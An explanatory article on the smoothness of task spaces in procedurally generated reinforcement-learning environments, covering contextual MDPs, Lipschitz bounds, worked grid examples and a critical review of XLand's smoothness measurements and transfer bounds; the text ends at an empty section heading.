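# Smoothness of Task Space in Procedurally Generated Environments: Why It Matters for Training and Evaluating Agents

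## What is a task space, and what does it mean for one to be smooth?

Procedural generation uses a computer program to create game levels, terrains or puzzles that would otherwise be made by hand. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, use it to get many training problems from one program. A *task space* is the set of problems that such a program can produce, together with a measure of the distance between any two of them. The space is *smooth* if problems that are close together are also similar in some stated respect, such as the length of the shortest route to the goal or the reward that a particular agent collects. The same space can be smooth in one respect but not in another.

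### Generators, levels and seeds

The program that builds environments is the *generator*, and each environment it builds, such as one maze, is a *level*. A *task* is a single problem for an agent, consisting of an environment, its starting state and its reward. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) describes a survival game whose generators take numbers such as the width of a gap that the agent must jump, the height of the cliffs and the number of predators. These numbers are the *generating parameters*, which theoretical papers call the *context*.

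Parameters seldom determine everything about a level. The rest comes from random draws, which are fixed by a number called the *seed*. *GTAGym* (2026), a collection of tasks inside a big-budget video game, separates the two by writing a level as $G(T, \theta; \xi)$, where the generator $G$ takes a template $T$ (the scene, the available objects and the scoring rule), parameters $\theta$ and a seed $\xi$. In the driving template, a user can ask for routes of 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. The generator rejects incompatible combinations, so some points within the permitted ranges correspond to no task.

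Routes of 300 and 310 metres are close to each other, but seeds 7 and 8 need not generate similar levels, because a seed is only a label. A parameter can also behave like a seed. A prototype from *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) computed each object's colour by scrambling its other parameters, so even a small change to those parameters produced a new colour.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The total reward that a policy collects on a task is its *return*. Researchers usually discount return by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. *Zero-shot transfer* means using a policy on a new task without further training. In the standard zero-shot protocol for Procgen, OpenAI's suite of generated games, the agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on the full range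 of levels that the generator can produce (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The *generalisation gap* is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. A small gap doesn't prove skill, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore want the gap reported alongside the test return, never in place of it.

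### The contextual Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a single task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. A task space needs a whole family of these. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied the family while thinking about visitors to a website, whose behaviour depends on age, location and device. Their contextual Markov decision process is a set of models that share the same states and actions. In the notation of Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, it is a tuple

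$$(C, S, A, M), \qquad M(c) = \{p^c, r^c, \mu^c\},$$

where $C$ is the set of contexts and $M$ turns each context $c$ into transitions, rewards and a starting distribution. In words: choose the parameters, and out comes a complete task. The context stays put for the length of an episode and can change only between episodes. The agent may see it, as in Modi and colleagues' setting, or may have to infer it, as in Hallak and colleagues'. The return of a policy $\pi$ in context $c$ is then a function of two arguments,

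$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

which is how Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, write it. Hold $\pi$ still, vary $c$, and $J$ traces out the policy's performance across the task space.

Kirk and colleagues' definition allows the context to be just a seed, so it covers Procgen. But there is no useful measure of distance between seeds, and smoothness can't be defined without one.

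### Lipschitz continuity

The standard way to make "a small change causes only a small change" exact is Lipschitz continuity. Take a function $f$ from one set, with distance $d_1$, to another, with distance $d_2$. Its Lipschitz constant, as Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is

$$K = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{d_2(f(x), f(y))}{d_1(x, y)},$$

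the steepest rate of change between any two points. If $K$ is finite, $f$ is Lipschitz, and a step of size $d$ in the input never moves the output by more than $Kd$. A function with a sudden jump has no finite $K$.

Modi and colleagues apply this to a task space directly. They call a contextual Markov decision process smooth if, for every state, every action and every pair of contexts,

$$\|p^{c_1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p^{c_2}(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 \le L_p\,\phi(c_1,c_2), \qquad |r^{c_1}(s,a) - r^{c_2}(s,a)| \le L_r\,\phi(c_1,c_2).$$

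Here $\phi$ is the distance between contexts, and the left-hand norm adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states.

When the parameters take only finitely many values, any property that stays finite has a Lipschitz constant, because there are only finitely many ratios to compare. For grids, mazes and most puzzles, saying that a space is Lipschitz therefore gives almost no information unless the size of the constant is also stated.

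### A door in a wall

In a 5 by 5 grid, an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom left. Row 3 is a solid wall except for one door, in column $c$. The column $c$ is the only generating parameter. The agent has to go down four rows and walk across to the door and back, so the shortest path has $4 + 2(c-1)$ steps.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One fixed policy has memorised the level with the door in column 1 and always moves down. Another takes the layout as input and follows a shortest path through the door.

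| Door | Tiles that differ from the top row's level | Shortest path | Return of "always down" | Return of "find the door" | Best move from row 2, column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| column 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | down |
| column 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.59 | right |
| column 5 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0.31 | right |
| filled in | 1 | none | 0 | 0 | no move helps |

If the property is path length and the distance is the number of columns between doors, the Lipschitz constant is 2, because each extra column adds one step out and one step back. If the distance is instead the number of tiles that differ, moving the door always changes two tiles (one closes, one opens), however far it moves. Moving it from column 1 to column 5 lengthens the path by 8, so the constant becomes 4.

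Filling the door changes only one tile, fewer than any move of the door, but makes the goal unreachable. Under the column distance, this level is outside the space because no value of $c$ describes it. Under the tile distance, it is the nearest neighbour of every other level. Path length then has no finite constant if an unreachable goal counts as an infinitely long path, and a constant of 21 if it counts as a ceiling of, say, 25 steps. With the same walls and agent, the constant used to judge the space's smoothness can go from 2 to infinity depending on which distance we choose and which levels we include.

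### Four places where smoothness can hold or fail

A change in the parameters can affect the level itself (its layout or physics), structural properties such as path length, the return of a fixed policy, and the best policy. Smoothness in one of these does not guarantee smoothness in the next.

Parameter settings that are far apart can produce the same level. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), which trains four-legged robots on generated terrain, a level is defined by eight parameters and a noise seed. One parameter is stair width, which has no effect when stair height is zero, so changing it then leaves the ground the same. In *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*, Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues (2022) argue that a good benchmark should let a researcher predict how a context will translate into the properties of a task, and they warn that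 generators with complicated control flow can obscure the distribution of tasks.

A small change to a level can cause a large change in its structure. Filling the door changes only one tile, but it removes the path. A small change in structure can also cause a large change in return, as the "always down" column of the table shows. Moving the door from column 1 to column 2 lengthens the shortest path by two steps, the smallest change possible in this family, yet the return of the memorised policy drops from 0.73 to zero. The return of the policy that finds the door drops by only 0.14, although path length is equally smooth for both. A claim that return is smooth must therefore specify a policy or class of policies.

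There is one route by which smoothness does carry through to return. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, show that if transitions and rewards are smooth in Modi and colleagues' sense, and the starting distribution does not depend on the context, then the return of every fixed policy (one that does not take the context as input) is Lipschitz, with a constant of at most

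$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_p R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. In the door grid, $L_r$ is 0 and $L_p$ is 2, because shifting the door by a column turns a certain step through into a certain bump against the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound comes to 180 per column, for a return that can never exceed 1. It is true and it rules nothing out.

The condition is also stronger than necessary. Cho and colleagues construct a family of tasks whose transitions change infinitely steeply at one context, but only in a state that the policy never visits. The steep change therefore doesn't affect the policy's return, which is the same in every context.

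*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the best achievable value is Lipschitz in the reward function with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy has no such guarantee. Suppose two actions tie for best in some state, and the policy picks the first. Xu raises the value of the second by $\varepsilon$ and works backwards to the reward function that would produce the new values. This reward function differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, but the second action is now the best. The switch happens for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. Keeping the old action loses little value, though, because it is now worse by only $\varepsilon$.

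Other flips lose the agent a lot of reward if it doesn't adjust. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example of each kind in an appendix. In the first, a grid has reward $cx$, where $x$ is the horizontal position, so the agent should go right when $c$ is positive and left when it is negative. The best direction reverses at $c = 0$, but near that point the choice hardly affects the reward. In the second, the agent can cross a treadmill to reach a room worth 10 or go to a room worth 1 instead. An agent slightly faster than the treadmill should cross it, but a slightly slower one gets pushed back and should settle for the room worth 1. A small change in speed can therefore abruptly change both the best policy and the best attainable reward. The door grid resembles the treadmill. When the door shifts by one column, the best move from row 2, column 1 switches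 from down to right, and an agent that keeps moving down never arrives.

### Smooth in what, and measured how?

The choice of distance matters as much for probabilities as for tiles. Asadi and colleagues consider an environment that moves the agent at random by $+k_1$ or $-k_1$, and a near copy that moves it by $+k_2$ or $-k_2$. They compare the resulting distributions over positions using three common measures. Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless the two step sizes are identical. Total variation, which measures how much probability the distributions place on different positions, is 1 whenever the possible positions do not overlap, however close they are. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, is $|k_1 - k_2|$.

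The norm in Modi and colleagues' condition is twice the total variation. If a robot's stride lengthens slightly with a parameter, this norm, applied to continuous positions, would class the robot as maximally rough, because every step lands somewhere new. Chapman and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, so the same robot counts as smooth. However, their bound on the change in value also requires the policy itself to vary smoothly and the discount factor to be low enough that small displacements do not compound over time.

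Whether two tasks have the same best policy also depends on how the policy is described. In the jumping game from *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the best play is to run right, jump once at a certain distance from an obstacle, and keep running. The best policies for an obstacle at position 25 and one at position 45 are different when written as timed lists of moves, but the same when written as a rule about distance to the obstacle.

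Some authors use "smooth" to mean Lipschitz continuity, and others use it more loosely. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) use the strict sense in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, where they designed the game world XLand so that small changes to a game would change its "properties of interest" only a little. *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks for AI agents, offers "a smooth distribution of tasks" in the looser sense. Its evidence is that, across all 63 combinations of six code modules, success rates fall as the agent has to write more of the modules. This is graded difficulty, an orderly trend across groups of tasks, and it doesn't show whether two neighbouring combinations are similarly hard. Smoothness doesn't require an orderly trend either. *Frontier Learning* (2026) generates levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from grid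 size, number of boxes and solution depth, and notes that a small grid with more boxes can be harder than a large grid with fewer. Difficulty could rise and fall like this and still change only a little from each setting to the next.

Smoothness affects how to interpret test scores, because a score on a sample of levels is a good estimate for the levels between them only if return changes little from one level to the next. It also affects the design of *curricula*, which are changing selections of training tasks, because an algorithm that changes the parameters in small steps relies on difficulty changing in small steps too. Finally, it affects comparisons between agents, because the same shift in parameters may be a much more severe test in one family of tasks than in another.

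## How was smoothness measured in XLand, and what did the measurements show?

XLand is a three-dimensional game world that DeepMind built to train agents on a very wide range of tasks. Stooke and colleagues wanted its task space to be vast, diverse and smooth, and they supported their claim to each property with a proof or a measurement. For smoothness, they measured how small edits affect the logical structure of the games and how hard the terrain is to navigate. They did not measure the effect on an agent's return.

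### Worlds, games and players

An XLand task combines a *world*, a *game* and the policies of any other players. The world is the starting state of the simulation: the terrain, the movable objects, and each player's position and gadget. The terrain is a grid of tiles on six floor levels, with ramps between levels. The Wave Function Collapse algorithm fills the grid one square at a time. After each choice, it updates which tiles can still go in the remaining squares.

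The generator can also make a new world that resembles an existing one. It biases the choice of tiles towards the existing layout and adds random noise to the variables that determine where objects and players start. XLand therefore produces neighbouring worlds through this procedure rather than by using neighbouring seeds.

Each player has a goal made up of *predicates*, statements about the current state that are either true or false, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". XLand has 212 predicates, built from four relations (near, on, see and hold). A goal joins predicates with AND, OR and NOT, so there can be several ways to meet it, each with several conditions. A player earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which its goal is true, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

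Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9 by 9 grid allows more than $10^{16}$ terrains. There are more than $10^{37}$ two-player games if each goal has three options of three predicates each, drawn from about 200 predicates. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), an agent in the final round of training played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. The agent therefore trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. If the task space is smooth in the right respect, experience with one task should help the agent with nearby tasks.

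### Mutating 9 by 9 worlds

Stooke and colleagues hypothesised that small changes to the terrain cause small changes in how hard a world is to navigate. To test this, they took a set of 9 by 9 worlds, applied up to 30 local mutations to each, such as moving a tile or changing a floor, and then compared pairs of worlds.

Their distance between worlds uses a height map $\tau(w)$, which gives each tile a height from 0 (the lowest floor) to 1 (the highest). A ramp counts as halfway between the floors that it joins. The distance is

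$$\|w-w'\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\tau(w)_{ij}-\tau(w')_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

Raising one tile by one floor gives a world at a distance of 0.2 from the original, and raising it from the bottom floor to the top gives a distance of 1.

To measure navigation, they turned each world into a graph. Every tile is a node, and an arrow runs from one tile to the next if a player can walk there, drop down to it or climb to it by a ramp. They then calculated two quantities for every pair of tiles:

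- The *shortest path* is the smallest number of moves from one tile to the other.
- The *resistance distance* treats each connection as an electrical resistor and takes the resistance between the two tiles. Extra routes lower it, as extra wires would.

If four flat tiles form a row, two neighbouring tiles have a shortest path of 1 and a resistance of 1. If they form a square, the shortest path between neighbours is still 1, but the resistance falls to 3/4 because a second path connects them through the other two tiles.

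Taking all pairs of tiles in a world gives a distribution of shortest paths and a distribution of resistances. Stooke and colleagues compared the distributions of two worlds using the *Cauchy–Schwarz divergence*,

$$D(p,q) = \log\!\int p^2 + \log\!\int q^2 - 2\log\!\int pq.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when they do not overlap. In the square of four tiles, two thirds of the pairs are 1 step apart and one third are 2 steps apart. In the row, half of the pairs are 1 step apart, one third are 2 steps apart and one sixth are 3 steps apart. The divergence between these two distributions is $\log(35/32)$, or about 0.09.

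Stooke and colleagues plotted the divergence between distributions of shortest-path lengths, and between distributions of resistances, against the difference in tile heights. In both cases, a straight line appeared to bound the points from above. They took this to suggest that both distributions are Lipschitz continuous with respect to tile heights.

The plots support the hypothesis only weakly. Any finite set of pairs of distinct height maps lies under some straight line, so the useful evidence is the absence of pairs with almost identical terrain and very different navigation. The sample contained only about 250 worlds, all produced by mutation. A larger search, or a deliberate search for exceptions, might find such pairs.

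One kind of exception follows from the definitions, because the height map records a ramp's height but not the direction it faces. Suppose a ramp has high floor to its north and east and low floor to its south and west. It could face north or east, and turning it changes which tiles a player can climb from without changing the height map. Two worlds that differ only in this way are at distance zero. If their path lengths differ, no finite Lipschitz constant exists for this distance.

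Stooke and colleagues also projected the worlds onto a plane and coloured each one by the entropy of its distribution, which measures how spread out the path lengths or resistances are. The colours change gradually across the plane, but some of this comes from the fitting, because they fitted the projection so that a world's distance from a central point would predict its entropy. To guard against overfitting, they used the symmetries of the grid to cut the number of trainable weights from 81 to 15.

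### A few mutations can change a world a lot

In their discussion of diversity, Stooke and colleagues report that a few mutations are enough to greatly change a world's characteristics. This is compatible with the claim of smoothness because the two findings are based on different distances, one counted in mutations and the other measured in height. A single mutation can raise a tile by one floor or by five, so worlds one mutation apart can be far apart in height. Navigation can therefore change slowly per unit of height but quickly per mutation.

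They regard this as an advantage because a search that makes local edits can reach very different worlds in a few steps. One part of XLand's training creates new worlds by mutating old ones. For algorithms that work this way, the number of mutations is the more relevant measure of distance, and by that measure the space is much less smooth than the plots of height suggest.

A distribution over all pairs of tiles can also hide a change that matters to the player. Suppose one corner of a flat room of 2 by 2 tiles is raised by a floor, without a ramp. A player can still drop down from the corner but can no longer climb up to it. Among the pairs that still have a path, two thirds are 1 step apart and one third are 2 steps apart, as before. If the distribution leaves out pairs with no path, the divergence is zero, even though reaching a sphere on that corner from below is now impossible, as the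 task was after the door was filled in the 5 by 5 grid.

XLand's generator can adjust a world to suit a game, so that every object the game mentions lies in the playable area. This makes impossible tasks rarer, but it is a separate repair step that the terrain measurements don't cover. The measurements also leave out the positions of objects, although moving the target from beside the player to somewhere out of sight means the player has to search for it instead of standing still.

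### Distances between games

The analysis of games is more exact, because it rests on counting. At each moment of play, some of the predicates in a game are true and the rest are false. Call each possible combination a *predicate state*, and let $N$ be the number of them. The distance between two goals is the fraction of predicate states in which one goal gives a reward and the other does not. The distance between two games is the average of this over their $n$ players:

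$$\|G-G'\| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|g_i-g'_i\|.$$

Stooke and colleagues studied how several properties vary with these distances. The *exploration difficulty* $\kappa(G)$ is the fraction of predicate states in which no player earns a reward. *Cooperativeness* is the number of predicate states in which every player earns a reward, divided by the number in which at least one does. *Competitiveness* is 1 minus cooperativeness. In hide and seek, for example, exactly one player earns a reward at any moment, so exploration difficulty is 0 and competitiveness is 1.

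Their Proposition 3.2 states that exploration difficulty is Lipschitz with constant 1:

$$|\kappa(G)-\kappa(G')| \le \|G-G'\|.$$

Their Theorem 3.2 concerns two-player games in which one player's goal $g'$ stays fixed and the other's changes from $g_1$ to $g_2$. If both games have exploration difficulty $k$, then

$$|\mathrm{coop}(g_1,g')-\mathrm{coop}(g_2,g')| \le \frac{1}{1-k}\,\|g_1-g_2\|.$$

A small example tests both results. Let $a$ be "the black cube is on the blue floor" and $b$ be "the yellow sphere is near the purple pyramid". Each can be true or false independently of the other, so there are four predicate states. In the original game, player 1's goal is $a$ and player 2's goal is $a$ AND $b$. The edit changes player 1's goal to $a$ AND $b$, the same as player 2's.

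| $a$ | $b$ | Who earns a reward in the original game | Who earns a reward in the edited game |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | nobody | nobody |
| false | true | nobody | nobody |
| true | false | player 1 | nobody |
| true | true | both | both |

Exploration difficulty rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because neither player gets a reward in three of the four states, up from two. Cooperativeness rises from 1/2 to 1. Player 1's reward changes in one of the four states, so the goal distance is 1/4. Player 2's goal stays the same, so the game distance is the average of 1/4 and 0, or 1/8.

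Exploration difficulty therefore changes by 1/4 over a game distance of 1/8. This contradicts Proposition 3.2, which allows a change of at most 1/8.

The error is in the appendix proof, which multiplies the game distance by $N$ and treats the result as the number of predicate states in which the rewards differ. But the game distance is also divided by the number of players, so the result can be too small. Stooke and colleagues use the same division elsewhere in the appendix, where changing one player's reward in a single state of a two-player game moves the game by $1/(2N)$, so the division is not a misprint in the definition.

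The proposition holds if its bound is multiplied by the number of players, $n$. If a state goes from rewarding somebody to rewarding nobody, or the reverse, at least one player's reward in that state must have changed. The number of such states is therefore at most the sum of the changes to all the goals, which is $nN$ times the game distance. In the example, the corrected bound is $2 \times 1/8 = 1/4$, which equals the actual change. The games in XLand's evaluation set have two or three players, so the constant is only 2 or 3, and exploration difficulty is still smooth.

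Theorem 3.2 uses the distance between goals, so this error does not affect it. Its proof assumes that both games have the same exploration difficulty, which isn't true in the example, but the bound holds without that assumption. Let $I$ be the number of states in which both players earn a reward and $U$ the number in which at least one does, so that cooperativeness is $I/U$. Suppose the edit changes player 1's reward in $z$ states. In each of these states, the edit changes $I$ by one if player 2 earns a reward there, and changes $U$ by one otherwise. Because $I$ cannot exceed $U$, the ratio changes by at most $z/U$, whichever game $U$ is taken from. Dividing $z$ and $U$ by $N$ gives the bound in the theorem. In the example, the bound is $2 \times 1/4 = 1/2$, which again equals the actual change.

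### When rewards are rare

The constant $1/(1-k)$ grows without limit as rewarding states become rare. If both players have the same goal, and it requires $m$ independent predicates to be true at once, only one predicate state in $2^m$ gives a reward, so the constant is $2^m$. XLand's evaluation games allow at most three predicates in each option, so the constant is at most 8 if the predicates are independent. It could exceed 8 in a generator that allowed more predicates per option.

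Even within XLand's limits, a small edit can change a game from fully cooperative to not cooperative at all. If both players want $a$ AND $b$ AND $c$, they always earn rewards together, so cooperativeness is 1. If one player's goal then gets a NOT in front of $c$, the players can never earn a reward at the same moment, so cooperativeness is 0. The new goal is only 1/4 away from the old one. XLand's game generator makes this kind of edit when it searches for a game with a chosen level of competitiveness.

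This steepness counts against smoothness, but it also helps make the game space diverse. Stooke and colleagues prove that changing one player's rewards can change the competitiveness of a two-player game while exploration difficulty stays the same. Counting the states that have to change gives a game distance of $|m|(1-k)/2$ for a change of $m$ in competitiveness. When $k$ is 7/8, a fully cooperative game has a fully competitive neighbour at a distance of 1/16.

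To check their results empirically, Stooke and colleagues made 1,000 variants of one game by editing one of its goals. The edits added or removed options and relations, or replaced one relation with another. They plotted the changes in exploration difficulty and competitiveness against distance from a chosen game, and included the theoretical bounds. They said the plots confirmed that the space is smooth.

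A correct bound follows from the definitions by counting, so no edit can violate it. The plots can show how close typical edits come to the bound. Only one goal changes in this test, so the bound on exploration difficulty should have a slope of 1 if the horizontal axis is the distance between goals, and 2 if it is the averaged distance between two-player games.

### Does a small distance mean a similar task?

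The distance between goals depends only on logic, so it can differ greatly from a player's sense of similarity. "Hold the purple sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere" are nearly the same task, and Stooke and colleagues say that colour should have a negligible effect on difficulty. But if the two predicates are independent, the goals disagree in half of the predicate states, so their distance is 1/2, the same as the distance from "hold the purple sphere" to any unrelated predicate.

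Goals with many conditions have the opposite problem. They can be close together even if they require completely different behaviour, because they are false in most states. Two unrelated goals with three independent predicates each are only 7/32 apart, and adding more predicates to each brings them closer.

Exploration difficulty has a similar weakness, because it counts every predicate state equally, however hard that state is to reach. As one-player games, "hold the purple sphere" and "do not hold the purple sphere" both have an exploration difficulty of 1/2, but a player can satisfy the second by standing still. Stooke and colleagues note that exploration difficulty can be read as a probability of reward only if all predicates are independent and equally likely to be true or false. In an actual world, though, a player usually starts with most objects out of reach.

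One XLand test task shows how large the gap can be. The agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The goal has three predicates, and one of their eight true/false combinations satisfies it. But the cubes have to stand roughly in a line with the purple one in the middle, and only a tiny share of the possible physical arrangements meets that condition. The agent moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds before reaching a correct arrangement.

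A small distance between goals doesn't guarantee a similar return either. With six independent predicates, the maximum in an XLand evaluation game, there are 64 predicate states. Two goals that disagree in one of them are 1/64 apart. A policy that reaches that state and stays there earns a reward at every remaining step under one goal and nothing under the other. The bound from *The Policy Cliff* doesn't help here, because it depends on the largest change in reward in any state, which is 1, the whole range of the reward.

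The agent receives its goal as an input, so it could respond to the change by behaving differently. The distance does not measure whether the agent would do so correctly.

### Worlds, games and players together

Stooke and colleagues tested worlds and games separately, but an agent always meets them together. They also describe the other players' policies as smoothly variable, but don't define a distance between policies. Their examples show how much worlds, games and other players can interact. If a player can earn rewards by holding either a purple or a yellow sphere, the best plan in an open room is to go to the nearer one. If another player grabs the purple sphere and runs off, the best plan may be to go for the yellow one. If the other player instead attacks on sight, it may be best to hide or attack first.

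In its summary, DeepMind describes the worlds as varying smoothly, but also notes that "even small changes in the components" can sometimes greatly change the challenge. Both statements can be true because path lengths can vary smoothly across worlds, and cooperativeness across games, without difficulty varying smoothly across the combined space.

The closest thing to a test with an agent comes from 42 hand-designed tasks, some of which are near copies of each other. The agent earned some reward in a task that required reaching an object across a gap, but never earned any in a version with a wider gap. It earned some reward in all three versions of a task about stopping a ball from rolling downhill, which differed in the player's gadget or the steepness of the slope. These few comparisons show only whether the agent ever earned a reward, but they suggest that an agent's success can drop suddenly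 with some changes to a task and hold steady with others, as the "always down" policy's success did in the door grid.

### AdA and the extended task space

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used an extended version of XLand to train AdA, an agent that learns from several attempts at the same task without changing its network's weights. Its score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new test tasks, and it improved about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Bauer and colleagues attribute this ability to adapt to an attention-based memory, an automatic curriculum, and training across "a vast, smooth and diverse task distribution".

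The extended version, XLand 2.0, adds *production rules*, which make objects disappear and others appear when a condition is met. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The agent may not see all the rules, so it often has to find them by experiment. With these rules, the space contains at least $10^{40}$ tasks.

Bauer and colleagues report no measurement of smoothness for XLand 2.0, and the measurements from 2021 don't carry over to it. If the goal is to hold a purple cube, and the rule just described is the only way to get one, then changing the rule to produce a yellow cube makes the task impossible. The terrain and the goal haven't changed, so both distances defined for the original XLand are zero. A distance for XLand 2.0 would also have to include the rules, and even then, changing one object in one rule could make a solvable task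 impossible.

The generator also deliberately adds dead ends, which are rules that use up objects, sometimes ones the agent needs, and leave only useless ones behind. Triggering one can make the task unsolvable for the rest of the attempt. The agent learns from dead ends to be careful about what it combines, but they also mean that changing a single action can determine whether it succeeds or fails.

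Bauer and colleagues compare XLand's smoothness with Minecraft's. They argue that researchers cannot control Minecraft's full simulation, which limits how smooth its task space can be. This is plausible, since a designer who controls every part of a simulator can choose to vary it in small steps. But control doesn't ensure smoothness, and they give no measurements for either environment.

Neither paper tested the effect of smoothness on training. Stooke and colleagues removed parts of their training method one at a time, including the filter that selects suitable tasks, but always trained in the same task space. Bauer and colleagues varied the network, its memory, the curriculum, and the number and complexity of the training tasks. In the complexity comparison, one agent trained in a single room and another on many terrains, but they also learned from different teacher networks, so even this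 comparison does not isolate the effect of terrain. Both papers' agents succeeded, which shows that training can work in these spaces but not how much smoothness contributed.

The comparison closest to this question varied the number of training tasks. Bauer and colleagues trained some agents on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) and others on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). At both network sizes, agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the larger network gained more.

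A larger pool may help because it puts training tasks closer to each new task. That would matter if similar tasks call for similar behaviour, but variety alone could also explain the gain. Stooke and colleagues point out that a few thousand test tasks sampled from a huge space can lie so far apart that the space no longer looks smooth. The experiment with the two pools changed only the density of the sample, not the smoothness of the space.

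## How far can a policy be expected to transfer in a smooth task space?

In task spaces simpler than XLand, each task is described by a few numbers, such as the stiffness of a spring or the length of a pole. For these spaces, there are theorems about how much return a policy loses when it is moved to a neighbouring task, and experiments that measure the loss. In both, the policy is trained on a *source* task and transferred zero-shot to a *target* task.

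### From smooth models to smooth returns

In a task space that is smooth in Modi and colleagues' sense, transitions and rewards change by at most $L_p$ and $L_r$ per unit of the distance $\phi$ between contexts. For a policy that ignores the context, Cho and colleagues bound the change in return between two contexts by comparing them state by state.

Let $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ be the discounted return that the policy collects from state $s$ in contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the action that the policy takes in $s$, the difference between them therefore splits into three parts:

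$$V_1(s)-V_2(s) = (r^{c_1}-r^{c_2}) + \gamma\sum_{s'}(p^{c_1}-p^{c_2})\,V_2(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}p^{c_1}\,\big(V_1(s')-V_2(s')\big).$$

- The rewards differ by at most $L_r\phi$.
- No value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from earning the largest reward for ever. The change in transition probabilities therefore contributes at most $\gamma L_p\phi R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
- The final sum averages the same difference one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference in any state, this sum is at most $\gamma\Delta$.

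Adding these gives $\Delta \le L_r\phi + \gamma L_p\phi R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$. Moving $\gamma\Delta$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$\Delta \le \left(\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_p R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\phi.$$

The policy's return is an average of these values over the starting states, so it can't change by more than this if both contexts have the same starting distribution.

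Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, $L_r = 0$ and $L_p = 0.01$. Moving one unit through the context space shifts at most half a percentage point of probability from some next states to others. The maximum return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.01^2 = 99$ per unit, so a policy that earns the maximum return on its source could earn as little as 1 on a target one unit away without violating the bound. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 5 only if the target lies within about 0.05 units of the source.

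No argument that uses only these constants could improve the bound by more than a factor of two. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step until it falls into a pit and nothing afterwards, with a $0.005c$ chance of falling at each step. This family of tasks has $L_p = 0.01$. The return is 100 at $c = 0$ and 67 at $c = 1$, and near $c = 0$ it drops by 49.5 per unit of $c$, half of what the bound allows. The drop is steep because the agent faces the extra risk at every step, and if it falls early, it loses almost all of the reward it would have earned.

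Changing the starting distribution matters much less because it affects each episode only once. If that distribution changes by at most $L_\mu$ per unit, Cho and colleagues add $L_\mu R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound. With $L_\mu = 0.01$, the bound rises from 99 to 100.

### The best return can't jump, but the best policy can

If no policy's return changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance, then neither does the best return. When $c_1$ and $c_2$ are a distance $\phi$ apart, a policy that is best in $c_1$ loses at most $K\phi$ of its return in $c_2$, so the best return in $c_2$ is at most $K\phi$ lower than in $c_1$. The same argument with $c_1$ and $c_2$ swapped shows that it is at most $K\phi$ higher. A policy that is best in $c_1$ therefore falls short of the best return in $c_2$ by at most $2K\phi$.

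Cho and colleagues describe a task with a single choice that shows how the best policy can change abruptly even when the task changes smoothly. In one context, action A earns 10 and action B earns 0. In another, A earns 5 and B earns 8. If these contexts are at $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ and the rewards change linearly between them, A earns $10-5c$ and B earns $8c$. The best return falls from 10 to about 6.15 at $c = 10/13$, where the best action switches from A to B, and then rises to 8.

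The bound doesn't cover policies that take the context as input, because such a policy can change its behaviour abruptly at the wrong context value. If it switches from A to B at $c = 0.5$, its return drops from 7.5 to 4 there, although every reward in the family changes smoothly.

### Small displacements can grow

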